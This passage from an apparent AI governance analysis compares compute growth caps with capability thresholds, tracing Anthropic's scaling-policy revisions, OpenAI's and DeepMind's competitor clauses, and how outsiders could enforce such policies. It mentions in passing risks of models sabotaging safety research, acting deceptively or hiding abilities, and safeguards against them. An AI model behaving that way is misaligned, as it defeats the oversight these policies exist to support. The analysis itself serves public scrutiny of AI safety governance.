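The Hugging Face break-in is an even better example because the harm came from a test. OpenAI hadn't rated any model "Critical" by then, and its monitoring didn't cover every training run and experiment in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

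A cap would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, since a developer that grows slowly can also run a badly isolated test. A cap only gives people more time to find such problems, and how much time depends on what it counts. At Epoch AI's 5x a year for compute and the standard 2.83x for methods, effective compute grows 100-fold in about 21 months. A 3x cap on raw compute would stretch this to 26 months, a gain of only five. A 3x cap on effective compute would stretch it to 50 months, which adds nearly two and a half years, but nobody can yet measure effective compute well.

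That extra time would help companies with thresholds too. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether models help people do dangerous biology, and complained that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. If effective compute grew more slowly, more of those results would arrive while they still applied to the models on sale.

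## Could anyone predict when development would stop?

Extra time to prepare is more useful to people who know how much of it they have. Under a growth cap, an outsider such as a government official or a rival company can calculate the largest training run a developer may do in any future year. A capability threshold depends on test results instead, and nobody can work out from the rule when a model will reach the threshold or whether the safeguards will be ready by then.

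### One developer under two rules

A hypothetical developer has used at most 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run so far and wants to increase that 5x a year, Epoch AI's figure for growth at the frontier. The table shows what an outsider could say today about the developer's largest run over the next three years.

| End of | Under a 3x cap on raw compute | Under a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | At most 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ |
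| Year 2 | At most 9 × 10²⁶ | Between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Year 3 | At most 2.7 × 10²⁷ | Between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁸ |

The higher figures in the last column apply if no test ever raises an alarm. The lower figure applies if the first test does and the developer never gets its safeguards ready. If methods improve 2.83x a year, effective compute grows about 14x a year, and the first test under a 4x rule is due after 6.3 months, when raw compute has grown 2.3x. By the third year, the highest possible figure is 54 times the lowest.

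The 4x rule would require five tests in those three years. If each had a one in five chance of raising an alarm, the developer would pass all five about a third of the time. At one in ten, it would pass them all 59% of the time, and at four in ten, only 8%. An outsider has no good way to estimate the chance of an alarm, and would also have to guess how far the developer had got with its safeguards, because an alarm doesn't stop development if they are already in place.

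### A forecast that came true

When Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy in September 2023, it publicly forecast that the ASL-3 requirements would become relevant "in the next year or two". It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months later.

That is a fair success, though the window was wide and the forecast was only that the requirements "may" become relevant. Anthropic also saw a real risk that the next generation of models would qualify, but when it published version 2.0 in October 2024, all its models were still at ASL-2. The forecast was also about when the requirements would apply, not when development would stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it activated the safeguards, so a reader who took "binding constraints" to mean a halt in 2024 or 2025 would have been wrong.

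### Thresholds that moved

Version 1.0 contained one figure that an outsider could have used to forecast a halt, the 50% pass mark on the self-replication tasks. Thirteen months later, Anthropic turned the mark into a checkpoint in version 2.0. A model that reached it would face further tests, and the company would speed up its work on safeguards, but stronger safeguards would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and now believed that abilities at that level didn't call for ASL-3. It may well have been right, but the change meant that an outsider could no longer forecast a halt by predicting when a model would pass the tasks.

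In the same version, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. Instead, it would have to use the best tests available at the time to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it thought it impractical to have the board approve them beforehand, and it worried that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. The change makes sense because a test can rule out a danger only while models do badly on it. Once they pass nearly every task, the score no longer shows how far their abilities exceed the test, and the company needs a harder one. But this means outsiders can no longer use the published scores to judge a model's abilities just as models get close to being dangerous.

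Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. It kept a list of the abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. The secrecy is defensible because publishing the list might have helped an attacker, but it left the public with only the general description.

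In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It expected these models to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it promised to explain in a future update. The threshold for AI that does AI research changed most often.

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None; an early guess that ASL-4 might include a model whose weights would give a malicious AI project a massive boost |
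| 2.0, October 2024 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or causes a dramatic acceleration, roughly 1,000x growth in effective compute in a year |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities as separate thresholds, with stricter security for the second |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research |

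The 1,000x figure is roughly two years of growth, at Anthropic's estimated rate of 35x a year, happening in one year. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic applied the same definition to a rate of 9x a year and got 81x, largely because it left out gains from post-training. An outsider who managed to measure growth of 200x a year would still find it well below the first figure and well above the second.

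Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but something else was slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Someone who had concluded from the June text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold could have found in July that it hadn't.

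Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's filings for investors, in which the company first warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and then, on 10 November, announced that it had. Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An outsider could therefore have known every test result for every model on sale and still not have predicted the announcement.

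Even the timing of Anthropic's next training run depended little on the published rules. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the main training run, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. The July policy said that Anthropic might pause in circumstances it hadn't listed, but nobody could have predicted from that sentence a delay of at least six weeks beginning in November.

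### Stopping because the tests can't tell

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 and most of OpenAI's "High" ratings were precautions. When Anthropic made precaution its policy in October 2024, it expected that it might go through a substantial period when it couldn't show that its models were close to a threshold but couldn't dismiss the risk either.

Requiring safeguards once tests can no longer rule out a danger is right for safety, because missing a real danger is far worse than adding an unnecessary safeguard. But it makes prediction harder, because the trigger date depends on the quality of the tests as well as the ability of the model. Suppose some ability becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 100 units. One company's test can rule out the danger in any model below 50 units, while another's can do so only below about 17. If both companies' effective compute grows 14x a year, the second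 must act five months before the first, even though their models are identical throughout.

When a company announces that it has strengthened its safeguards "as a precaution", the model may therefore be nearly dangerous, or the tests may be poor. After OpenAI's inconclusive trial with anthrax and abrin, outsiders learned more about the limits of the evidence than about the product from the "High" rating OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent.

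The decision also depends on how much evidence the company requires of itself. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to map the most likely ways an attacker could use a model, find strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, make a serious effort to draw those skills out with the safety training removed, and estimate informally how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was good enough. If a model fell just below a threshold, the officer could choose to limit its further training to less than the usual 4x. Careful people could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so an outsider would have to predict how these two would judge it.

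### The changing test schedule

The dates of the tests also became harder to work out. Version 2.0 kept the 4x rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and version 2.1 changed neither. The July 2026 version has no compute interval. Anthropic instead promises a Risk Report on its models' dangers and the state of its safeguards every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

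This is an improvement for someone waiting to hear from the company, since a report at least has a latest date. But it is a looser limit on how much can change between assessments. At 14x a year, the two rules in version 2.0 required tests at nearly the same time, about every six months. If the pace of progress had doubled, the 4x rule would have required the next test after about three months. A reporting date doesn't move when research speeds up, and the separate analyses depend on Anthropic judging that a model is significantly more capable or dangerous.

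Outsiders also could not have tracked the 4x rule precisely while it lasted. In version 2.0, Anthropic called its way of measuring effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace the measure.

### Risk without numbers

Siméon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, anticipated much of this in October 2023. His main complaint was that responsible scaling policies skip the first step of ordinary risk management, in which an organisation states how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. The organisation then lists the ways harm could occur, estimates the risk from each, and adds protection until the total falls below that limit. Responsible scaling policies instead start with symptoms, such as a model's score on a biology test, and never show how those relate to the chance of a disaster.

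He took an example from METR's original proposal, in which a model becomes too dangerous when it makes most people with a life sciences degree as good at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs are without AI. Without a stated level of risk, he argued, nobody can say why the threshold should be most people, or whether it would be acceptable if a tenth of them could do it. He also objected to Anthropic's remark that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the world, since that might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He found one in ten alarming and thought that Anthropic's staff couldn't demonstrate one in a thousand.

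Campos cited nuclear power, where the American regulator requires that a reactor design suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and the best plants achieve about once in a million years. A limit like that lets others check whether a company has kept its promise, and stops the company from changing the standard later. The companies did not take up the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the first version of Anthropic's policy as setting out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Neither that version nor the one from July 2026 gives the acceptable level as a probability.

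Evan Hubinger, who had helped to draft Anthropic's policy, replied under the post that he agreed the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was over whether they made stronger regulation easier to pass later, and he expected many chances to revise the rules. This is a reasonable political defence of the policies, but it does not answer the complaint about measurement.

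Numbers would have fixed the standard for a halt, so a company couldn't decide afterwards what it had meant by "unlikely". But someone would still have had to estimate the risk of each new model, and those estimates are very rough. When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew, some put the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction above 1%, and as high as 5%. Anthropic has had a model under ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, but humanity's survival since then is weak evidence against those estimates, because even at 5% a year the chance of surviving this long would have been about 92%. Campos recognized this problem, and quoted an account of the early nuclear industry in which plants failed so rarely that people could believe what they liked about the failure rate. He argued that engineers got better at such estimates by making them, and proposed that an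 independent panel begin with narrower questions, such as the yearly chance that a particular country steals an ASL-3 model. Outsiders could then have debated a specific figure and tracked how it changed over several years.

### What a cap leaves unknown

A cap would have spared outsiders most of this guesswork, but it makes only raw compute predictable. After three years under a 3x cap, the imagined developer may train with 27 times its original raw compute, and everyone knows that from the start. Its effective compute also depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve 2.1x a year, effective compute will have grown about 250-fold. At 8.4x a year, Anthropic's rough figure with post-training included, it will have grown 16,000-fold. These outcomes differ by a factor of 64, slightly more than the factor of 54 in raw compute under a threshold.

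If the 3x applied to effective compute instead, the official limit would be predictable in the quantity that matters more, but the developer would no longer know how many chips it may use. The largest run allowed in year three would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if methods improved 2.83x a year, and 2.9 × 10²⁶ if they improved 2.1x a year. The rule would therefore need an agreed estimate of progress in methods, revised every year, and each revision would raise or lower every developer's limit.

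A cap could also change. Anthropic rewrote its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, and a company that had voluntarily adopted a growth limit could have rewritten that too. The schedule of permitted runs would be reliable only as long as the company kept its promise to follow it.

Even with a cap, nobody would know when models will become dangerous. Suppose they become dangerous somewhere between 10 and 1,000 times today's effective compute, and nobody knows where. If effective compute grows 14x a year, models will reach that point between ten months and 2.6 years from now. If a cap holds growth to 3x a year, they will reach it between 2.1 and 6.3 years from now. The cap delays the danger in every case, but anyone planning for the date would face a window of about four years instead of less than two.

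## What became of the promise to pause?

Anyone forecasting a halt also has to guess whether a company would keep its promise to pause. These promises had exceptions from the beginning, and companies widened the exceptions in 2024 and 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause and kept only two narrow promises.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause" scaling, or hold back new models, if its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency". As GovAI quotes it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent without intervention, and if AI would help in the defence. This exception would not have covered an ordinary rival with weak safeguards.

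METR had suggested a broader exception for developers with dangerous rivals, but a company would have found it painful to use. The company would have had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was "no longer safe", and that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks.

Both are competitor clauses, which let a company loosen its own rules because of what other developers do. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic moved much closer to METR's version. It described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a new footnote said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The justification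 for the exception also changed, from using AI to defend against an attacker in 2023 to marginal risk in 2024, the idea that one more company adds little to a danger a rival has already created. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept both the commitment and the footnote.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework and began describing some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

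OpenAI followed in April 2025 with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which cut the four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical". It tracked three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" model needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before release, and strong security while OpenAI was developing it. At "Critical", OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. That is one of the plainest promises to stop in any of these documents. But OpenAI had not yet written the standard, and the halt would last only until it did. (OpenAI also required safeguards to be in place during the development of a "Critical" model.)

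For AI self-improvement, the halt could come late. OpenAI must stop when a model reaches the "Critical" level, which either of two signs can show. One is that the model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would bring as much progress as fifteen months in 2024 before this sign required OpenAI to stop. The other sign, an AI agent that does research better than human scientists, should appear earlier. A "High" model, which helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, triggers only security controls.

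OpenAI also added a clause about competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own, but only after confirming that this had happened and publicly acknowledging the change. It would also have to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

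| Policy | What another developer has to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, September 2023 | Keep scaling at unacceptable risk after the company has tried every other remedy | Keep scaling, while admitting that this is no longer safe |
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Threaten imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent | Loosen its restrictions |
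| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Leave some of its own protocols unadopted |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards publicly, while staying more protective than the rival |

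By the spring of 2025, all three companies had said publicly that their rivals' actions could lead them to change their own safeguards. None of them had to try every other remedy first, a condition METR had suggested.

### What Anthropic promised in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic split its old rules into plans it would carry out regardless of what others did, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it would promote but couldn't "commit to following" alone.

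| When AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level thieves |
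| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong case that the models won't do this in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and study Claude's behaviour systematically | Make a strong case that no user, no insider (including the chief executive) and no model could cause a catastrophe |

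Under the old policy, the recommendations in the last column were roughly what Anthropic had to achieve before it could continue. As GovAI describes the change, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

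Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), protection against misuse, and policy. Anthropic publishes the goals and grades itself on them, but they aren't "hard commitments". It said it would try not to weaken a goal just because it had missed it. By April 2026 it had completed two goals, launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

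In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the danger. If its case depends partly on how much risk its models add to an industry it already considers very dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major part of the case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These duties are a milder version of METR's condition that a developer using the exception should say its scaling is unsafe.

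### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Both concern models that Anthropic calls "highly capable".

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
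- **Its rivals are careful.** There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

Under a third commitment, if a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

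The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead has a time limit, because a delay uses up the lead. If a company is six months ahead and stops completely, it can delay for at most six months before its rivals catch up. Anthropic could resume sooner, since it doesn't say how small a lead has to be before it stops being significant. The promise about careful rivals doesn't apply if even one developer near the frontier can't show that its models are safe.

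A close race in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these two cases. Anthropic did not promise to delay in that case, although worry about it led the company to rewrite the policy. It also warned that it would often lack the information to tell which case it was in.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applied the term only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that helped experts design a new pathogen but couldn't automate research would trigger neither promise. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, so whether it must delay now depends mostly on what its rivals have and how careful they are.

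The four updates between April and July restored a little of what Anthropic had removed. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. This is much weaker than "we commit to pause", since a company can consider pausing and decide not to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. With version 3.4, Anthropic stopped giving the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, citing the sensitivity of some material. It promised them to at least 200 employees and gives other staff with ordinary clearance a lightly redacted version.

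### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued without any, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

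Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended it more fully, writing that a voluntary pause by careful companies had never been a core goal of his. He had wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and he thought they could do both without being ironclad.

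Karnofsky had also seen how the old policy worked in practice. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years, and people generally took those thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought the staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the models wouldn't reach the thresholds soon.

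The prospect of a pause also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would have required a costly halt. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. Such pressure is a serious problem for any capability threshold that a company enforces on itself, because the people who make the finding would also suffer from it.

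Karnofsky's other objection was that a pause might not persuade anyone. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected companies to spend a long time unable to show that the risk was either low or high, and thought that a halt during that time would look like a false alarm. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were more hopeful. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act. Neither side could cite a case, since no leading developer had stopped for long under such a policy when they wrote.

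Karnofsky and his company, Anthropic, don't quite agree about the problem. Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, in which every developer might be better off if they all slowed down. Karnofsky wrote that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If Anthropic is right, an agreement that developers could verify might be enough to slow them all, and its promise to match careful rivals is a useful step towards one. If Karnofsky is right, some developers would refuse or cheat, and only governments could slow them.

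Either way, the argument for continuing holds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its models add to it. Outsiders can't measure this, and any developer can believe it about itself. If five companies each conclude that the other four have already created most of the risk, none of them stops. Anthropic's rules for marginal-risk arguments make that reasoning public but don't prevent it. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

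### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was right to admit early that it wouldn't keep its previous commitments, but that it had still broken promises people had relied on. He complained that the company had benefited from the promise to pause and should face some consequence for withdrawing it, though he rejected the view that it should pause simply because it once said it would.

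There is good evidence that people took the promise as firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He also quoted a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft it, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. In 2026, Hubinger answered that he had only been describing what the text required, and hadn't claimed that it would never change. He now thought people should put less weight on the theory behind these policies, because it depended on governments turning them into regulation.

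In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka answered that the most important condition had never been in the text, which was that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they could change the policy. He was right about the procedure, since the board could always amend the policy after consulting the Trust. But every company policy can be amended, and people still distinguish between a rule that a company is reluctant to change and a statement of its current plans. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded most of the point. He wrote that early versions contained "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through", and that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had nonetheless made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were.

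Anthropic did not use the exception in its footnote, which applied if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but removed the general promise anyway. Karnofsky considered waiting and invoking the exception later, but worried that this would teach other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought that staff couldn't work towards the old safeguards and the new roadmap at once. Those are sensible reasons, and an orderly revision is better than a panicked one. Still, the footnote turned out to be a poor guide to when the promise might lapse.

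According to Thomas, Anthropic staff were discussing a policy of the new kind by January 2025, and drafts close to the final version were widely visible inside the company for at least three months before publication. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had meanwhile used the old commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and push for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas partly accepted the point about recruitment but disputed that the commitments had made regulation less likely. Karnofsky was surprised by how few people had specified what Anthropic had promised them and which decisions depended on it.

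Williams and Freund, who wrote for GovAI but speak for themselves, began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon or argue its way around. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. Their main worries were that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing anything comparable. They noted, too, that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

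Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic has postponed its next main training run from November 2026 to January, which shows that a company can delay without having promised to. The postponement could be an early test of Mowshowitz's view, though it is short and the company hasn't said what it cost.

### Would one company's growth cap have lasted longer?

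A growth cap that Anthropic adopted alone would probably have collapsed sooner than its promise to pause did. If it had limited its raw compute growth to 3x a year from September 2023, while rivals starting from the same point grew 5x, it would have had 60% of their compute after a year and 36% after two. Its largest training runs would have been nearly four months behind theirs after the first year and about nine months behind in February 2026, when it dropped the promise. The promise had never forced Anthropic to stop, but a cap would have put it further behind every year, and its leaders could have made the argument about careless rivals from the start.

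A competitor clause that lifted the cap whenever rivals grew faster would have made the cap void from the day Anthropic adopted it.

The nearest real precedent is informal. In Anthropic's early years, several people, including Mowshowitz, understood that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, which would have limited its pace to that of its rivals. Habryka says the evidence for what Anthropic promised is largely private, so it is hard to tell how firm the promise was. By April 2026 Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier, and the company's defenders were saying it had never promised otherwise.

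A cap would have held up better in one respect, because it takes effect without anyone having to declare a model dangerous. The pressure that Karnofsky described would therefore have had less effect. A company that wanted to exceed 3x would have had to change the number publicly, whereas a company bound by a capability threshold can reword the threshold or reinterpret a test. This advantage mostly disappears if the cap counts effective compute, because a company close to the limit would be tempted to conclude that its methods were improving slowly.

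Habryka believes that safety advocates should have asked governments for limits on training compute in 2023, and that most of the field's effort went into tests and company commitments instead. He estimates that about 60% of its talent and funding moved that way, which others in the discussion thought overstated. One reply was that there had been almost no political support for limiting the size of training runs, only for requiring developers to report large ones. That may well be true, but it describes what officials wanted after many of the people best placed to argue for a limit had spent two years promoting something else.

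## Who could hold a company to its policy?

A company that sets its own limit, whether as a growth rate or as a capability threshold, can break it, reinterpret it or drop it. Outsiders can enforce the limit only if they can see a breach, somebody has the power to object, and the company loses something if the objection succeeds. In 2023 neither kind of limit met the last two conditions, because companies answered only to their own boards and to public opinion. Outsiders could have spotted a breach of a growth cap more easily than a breach of a capability threshold, though not as easily as the cap's simple arithmetic suggests.

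### Traces of a training run

Training a frontier model takes equipment that is hard to hide. Grok 4's training run used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand A100 processors running at full speed would need about six months to do that much computation, and at 400 watts each they would draw 40 megawatts before cooling. A developer has to buy or rent the chips, house them and power them, so chipmakers, cloud companies, utilities and investors all hold records. An inspector who collected those records could work out an upper limit on the compute the developer used in a year.

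That is still only an upper limit. Suppose a cap allows 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a developer's largest run, and the developer has enough chips for 9 × 10²⁶ a year. It might do three permitted runs, one run at three times the limit, or one permitted run while the other chips serve customers. The electricity bill would be much the same in each case. To find out which had happened, the inspector would need records from inside the data centre showing which chips worked together, for how long and on what.

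The developer could also get around a cap by splitting the training. It might train one model up to the cap, use it to generate training data for a second, and train the second up to the cap, so that the second benefits from both runs. Or it might stop a run at the cap and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. A carefully written cap could count all the compute that contributed to a model, but the more it counts, the more access the inspector needs.

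Developers now often don't publish the compute used for their finished models, so outsiders such as Epoch AI have to estimate it. An estimate that might be wrong by a factor of two can expose a developer that used ten times its limit, but not one that used 1.5 times. Under a cap of 3x growth per year, a factor of two is about seven and a half months of permitted growth. Even so, outsiders can measure raw compute independently, which they can't do with a company's test results.

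### Breaches that only the company could see

Most of the evidence about compliance with a responsible scaling policy comes from tests that a company runs on its own models, often before anyone outside has used them. The most detailed early record of breaches is one that Anthropic published about itself. When it replaced version 1.0 of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the rules:

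- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy with new ones, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the 6x safety buffer.

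Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It was surely right about the three days. The missing techniques are more worrying, since a test that doesn't bring out everything a model can do may miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic began to track such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the policy. Each change had a sensible reason, but a company that can amend its rules after a lapse has unusual freedom. Outsiders would have struggled to find any of this without the company's own account, and a less candid developer could have had more lapses and published nothing.

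Even an honest company may not know whether it has complied with its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Outsiders could examine the report, but anyone who thought Anthropic had drawn the line in the wrong place could only offer a different judgement.

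### Overseers inside the companies

Besides its Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic has an anonymous reporting channel for employees. In early 2026 it added more ways to report and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Under version 3.0, according to GovAI, a third party also reviews each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can check that a report came out on time, but doesn't assess whether the company judged the danger correctly.

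An outside reviewer examines a Risk Report itself only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic decides that it has redacted the report significantly. The reviewer then assesses, among other things, whether the redacted passages would change the conclusions. Anthropic argued that broader review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund answered that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

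Version 3.2, in April 2026, partly answered this criticism by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over external review and requiring the company to brief the trustees regularly. Trustees who doubt a report can now get a second opinion from a reviewer the managers didn't choose alone, but these additions don't let them stop a training run.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive, and outsiders would rarely hear about a disagreement between them. When outsiders accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February 2026, the company cited the group's judgement in its defence.

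### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released days earlier as its first launch rated "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI didn't appear to have added them before release.

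OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said it had intended the extra safeguards only for models that combined "High" cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and the judgement of experts, including the advisory group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

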